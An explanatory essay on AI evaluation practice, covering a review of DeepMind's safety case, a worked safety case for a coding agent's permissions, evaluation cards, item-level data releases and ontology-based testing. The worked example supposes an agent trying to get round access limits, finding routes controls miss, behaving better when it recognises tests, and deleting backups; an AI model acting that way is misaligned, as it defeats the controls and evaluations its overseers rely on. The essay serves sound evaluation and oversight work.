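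Barrett and colleagues praise DeepMind for making the argument explicit and publishing it, which made their review possible. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to approve deployment or meant it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard. Some of their findings are about departures from their preferred format, which Bloomfield helped to develop, and these aren't necessarily mistakes in reasoning. But the undefined terms and the gap between the narrow and broad claims would be problems in any format.

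### A small programme, built from the top

Suppose a company wants to let a coding agent work in its repositories. It wants to be able to claim that "this coding agent stays within its granted permissions in this company's repositories."

The word "granted" is ambiguous. An agent assigned to fix a web page might be able to open the payroll repository because an administrator forgot to remove its access. If "granted" means whatever the software allows, the agent has been granted access to payroll, and the claim is true of almost any agent. The company therefore lists what the agent may and may not do. The agent may read and edit files in the repository named in its task, run that repository's tests and propose changes for a person to review. It may not open other repositories, read passwords, alter access settings or release software.

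"Stays within" is ambiguous too, since an agent might try something forbidden and fail. The company decides that only a completed action counts against the claim, but it keeps a separate count of attempts. The full claim is now that, for the next three months, version 12 of the agent, doing maintenance work in these 40 repositories, will complete a forbidden action in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks.

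| Sub-claim | Test | Result that defeats it | When to test again |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list settles what the agent may do | Two engineers separately classify 200 past actions | They disagree about an action and no rule settles it | New tool, repository or kind of task |
| The log records every relevant action | Staff perform 100 known actions, some of them forbidden, on dummy files | Any action is missing from the log | Change to logging or tools |
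| Access controls block forbidden actions | Staff try 300 forbidden actions from the agent's account | Any action succeeds | Change to accounts or access settings |
| The agent rarely attempts forbidden actions in ordinary work | The agent does 600 past tasks in a copy of the repositories | Any attempt | New model, instructions or memory |
| The agent stops and asks when it lacks the access to finish | The agent gets 300 tasks that need forbidden access | It tries to get round the limit in more than three tasks | New model, instructions or memory |
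| Live work resembles the tests | Staff compare live and test logs every week | A live breach, or common tasks that the tests left out | Continuous |

If all 600 ordinary tasks go well, the company can be 95 percent confident that the agent attempts a forbidden action in fewer than 0.5 percent of such tasks. If the controls block all 300 staff attempts, they probably miss fewer than 1 percent. Multiplying the two limits gives 0.005 percent, or 1 in 20,000, which is better than the target. The company can be at least 90 percent confident that both limits hold.

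However, the multiplication needs to be justified, because it assumes that the controls block the agent's attempts as reliably as the staff's. An agent might find a route that no employee thought of, and the controls could miss that route every time. To check, the company could collect the attempts that agents make on the 300 obstructed tasks and test the controls against them.

An agent that does nothing would pass most of these tests. The company should therefore count a task as a trial only if the agent got far enough to have a chance of breaking a rule, and should test separately whether the agent is useful. It also should not record tasks with incomplete logs as passes. If 12 of the 600 tasks have incomplete logs, the observed rate of attempts could be anywhere from 0 to 2 percent.

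Suppose the agent tries to get round its limits in five of the 300 obstructed tasks, two more than the company allows. Raising the allowed number to five would make the test pointless. The company could rewrite the agent's instructions and test it on new tasks. Or it could narrow the claim to tasks that a person has already checked for access problems, but it would then also need evidence that the check works.

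This structure saves work when the supplier updates the model, because the fourth and fifth sub-claims expire but the list, the log and the access controls are unaffected. If the agent behaves better in tests because it recognises them, the weekly comparison with live work might reveal the difference.

### Cards, item-level data and ontologies

Several recent proposals would help people to build or check such arguments. Two of them, confusingly, are called evaluation cards.

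*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for tracing published results. It replaces the usual "this model got this score on this benchmark" with a path of up to five levels. For example, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on MATH can be traced to accuracy on the advanced-mathematics part of a version called MATH-500, as reported by Artificial Analysis. The card also flags missing settings, shows whether the developer or an outsider ran the test, and marks results that may not be comparable.

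Reuel and colleagues applied this to about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2 percent of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their results differed by more than a 5 percent threshold in about half of the cases. These figures come from automated collection, so some settings may be public in places the system didn't read.

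The other card, from Jo and Wilson, records the theory of capability behind a score. They want evaluators to state and defend the assumptions they use to turn answers into an estimate of ability. For the coding agent, Reuel and colleagues' card would show which version the company tested and with what settings. Jo and Wilson's would prompt the company to explain why it gives every task equal weight when some tasks offer far more chances to break a rule. Neither card by itself would establish whether the result is good enough to allow the agent to work on real code.

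A third proposal comes from *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), which argues that evaluators should publish each question, the test conditions, the model's response and its score, wherever law and ethics allow. Every test run already produces these records, but evaluators usually discard them once they have the average. With the records, other researchers can find faulty questions, look for signs of contamination and check whether the results are consistent with the items measuring one thing. They can't tell from the average alone, for instance, whether newer models do better because they are more able or because the questions were in their training data.

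Publishing questions could help developers train models on them. Evaluators could withhold the wording and release only item numbers and scores. That would be enough for many statistical checks, but someone looking for badly written questions needs to read the wording. The company in the example couldn't publish its private code, though it could show the full records to an outside auditor.

The fourth proposal, *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (Hollek, Zargham and Kumar, 2026), would organise the tests themselves using two ontologies, one for the subject and one for the evaluation process. An ontology is a machine-readable description of the concepts in a field and how they relate. Experts break each broad requirement into criteria that a single response can meet or fail, with "cannot be determined" as a third verdict, and weight each criterion by how bad a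 failure would be. Coverage is the weighted share of criteria tested. If the coding agent's list had eight minor rules with a weight of 1 each and two rules about passwords and releases with a weight of 6 each, testing only the eight minor rules would cover 8/20, or 40 percent.

In their example, a chatbot advises the public during a measles outbreak and "must not increase transmission risk". The criteria include asking about vaccination when the user's status is unknown, declining to answer questions about other diseases, and explaining how measles spreads when the topic is public transport. A chatbot could meet all three and still tell someone with a rash to go to work. Splitting up the requirement makes it testable, but someone has to argue that the criteria together are enough to satisfy it. DeepMind's safety case lacked this kind of argument in places.

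Hollek and colleagues also hope to compare results across languages and countries by keeping the process fixed while the subject matter changes. They liken this to item response theory, but that method can compare results on different questions only because it estimates each question's difficulty from data. Two vaccine chatbots, one tested in Senegal and the other in Peru, may be judged on the same kinds of criteria but asked questions of very different difficulty.

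Evidence that anyone has adopted these ideas is only modest. Reuel and colleagues have a working system with results from 30 organisations, but it mostly gathers what people had already published. They note that earlier documentation schemes were never widely adopted. The item-level proposal comes with OpenEval, a collection of over 10.7 million responses from 444 models, some of it converted from HELM. OpenEval shows that a common format is feasible, but it doesn't show that evaluators have agreed to use it. Hollek and colleagues published their method on 30 September 2026, partly to encourage others to adopt it. Safety cases have advanced further, since a leading developer has published one and outsiders have reviewed it.

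### Whose definitions, and at what cost?

Some critics worry that a common standard would impose one group's definitions on everyone. Branford and Kraft argue that influential benchmarks already do this. They cite a study by Kraft and two colleagues of 20 question-answering datasets. Several of the datasets contained too many questions about men and Western places, and elite Western institutions had created most of the popular ones. Models score well on a benchmark like this when their answers reflect what its makers know, and once regulators and buyers rely on it, developers have good reason to optimise for it.

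Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, raises a related problem about values. People disagree about religion, abortion, and freedom versus security, so a benchmark with one correct answer to such questions takes a side. To describe a model's tendencies without declaring any country right, Johnson compares the spread of its answers with the spread of answers to the World Values Survey in different countries. On whether people would mind having gay neighbours, one model's answers were closest to those in Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those in the Netherlands.

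One reply is that most of the proposals above would standardise how evaluators state a claim, not what they claim. Jo and Wilson don't impose a theory of capability, and Hollek and colleagues leave the subject ontology to experts in each field. Two evaluators using the same card could still define fairness in opposite ways, but a reader would at least see that their definitions differed.

That reply is good but incomplete. A form influences what people report, because they tend to neglect whatever it has no box for. Someone also has to choose the experts who approve an ontology. And a city that must accept or reject a chatbot can't adopt every definition of fairness at once. Explicit claims make it easier to object to the city's choice, but they don't give the people affected any say in it.

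The companies' interests make this more pressing. In September 2026, OpenAI called for international standards that would create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Shared definitions would help regulators, but a company that helps write them might prefer ones its models can meet. Branford and Kraft recall that OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and that this stayed secret until OpenAI had used the benchmark to promote a new model. A standard requiring evaluators to disclose who paid for a test would have revealed the funding earlier.

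Standards could also slow down new tests. One round of the DeepMind review took about four person-months over three months, while OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a firm decision about Astra in under four weeks. If every test needed a full safety case, evaluators would always be behind, and small research groups would suffer most.

Some of the proposals try to reduce this burden. Many fields in Reuel and colleagues' cards are filled in automatically, and the cards remain useful when other fields are blank. Organisations can also match the amount of paperwork to the decision. A researcher who discovers that an agent deletes backups should be able to warn people the same day with one reproducible log. A company that wants to claim its agent never deletes backups should have to set out the whole argument, because it is asking others to rely on the agent not doing something.

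Barrett and colleagues also warn that, if standards succeed, a safety case could become one more document to file for compliance, when they want organisations to use it to understand a system. The company with the coding agent could complete every row of its table and still learn little if nobody was trying to prove the claim wrong. For this reason, Barrett and colleagues set out to show that DeepMind's system was not safe to deploy, and recommend that other reviewers write counter-cases too.
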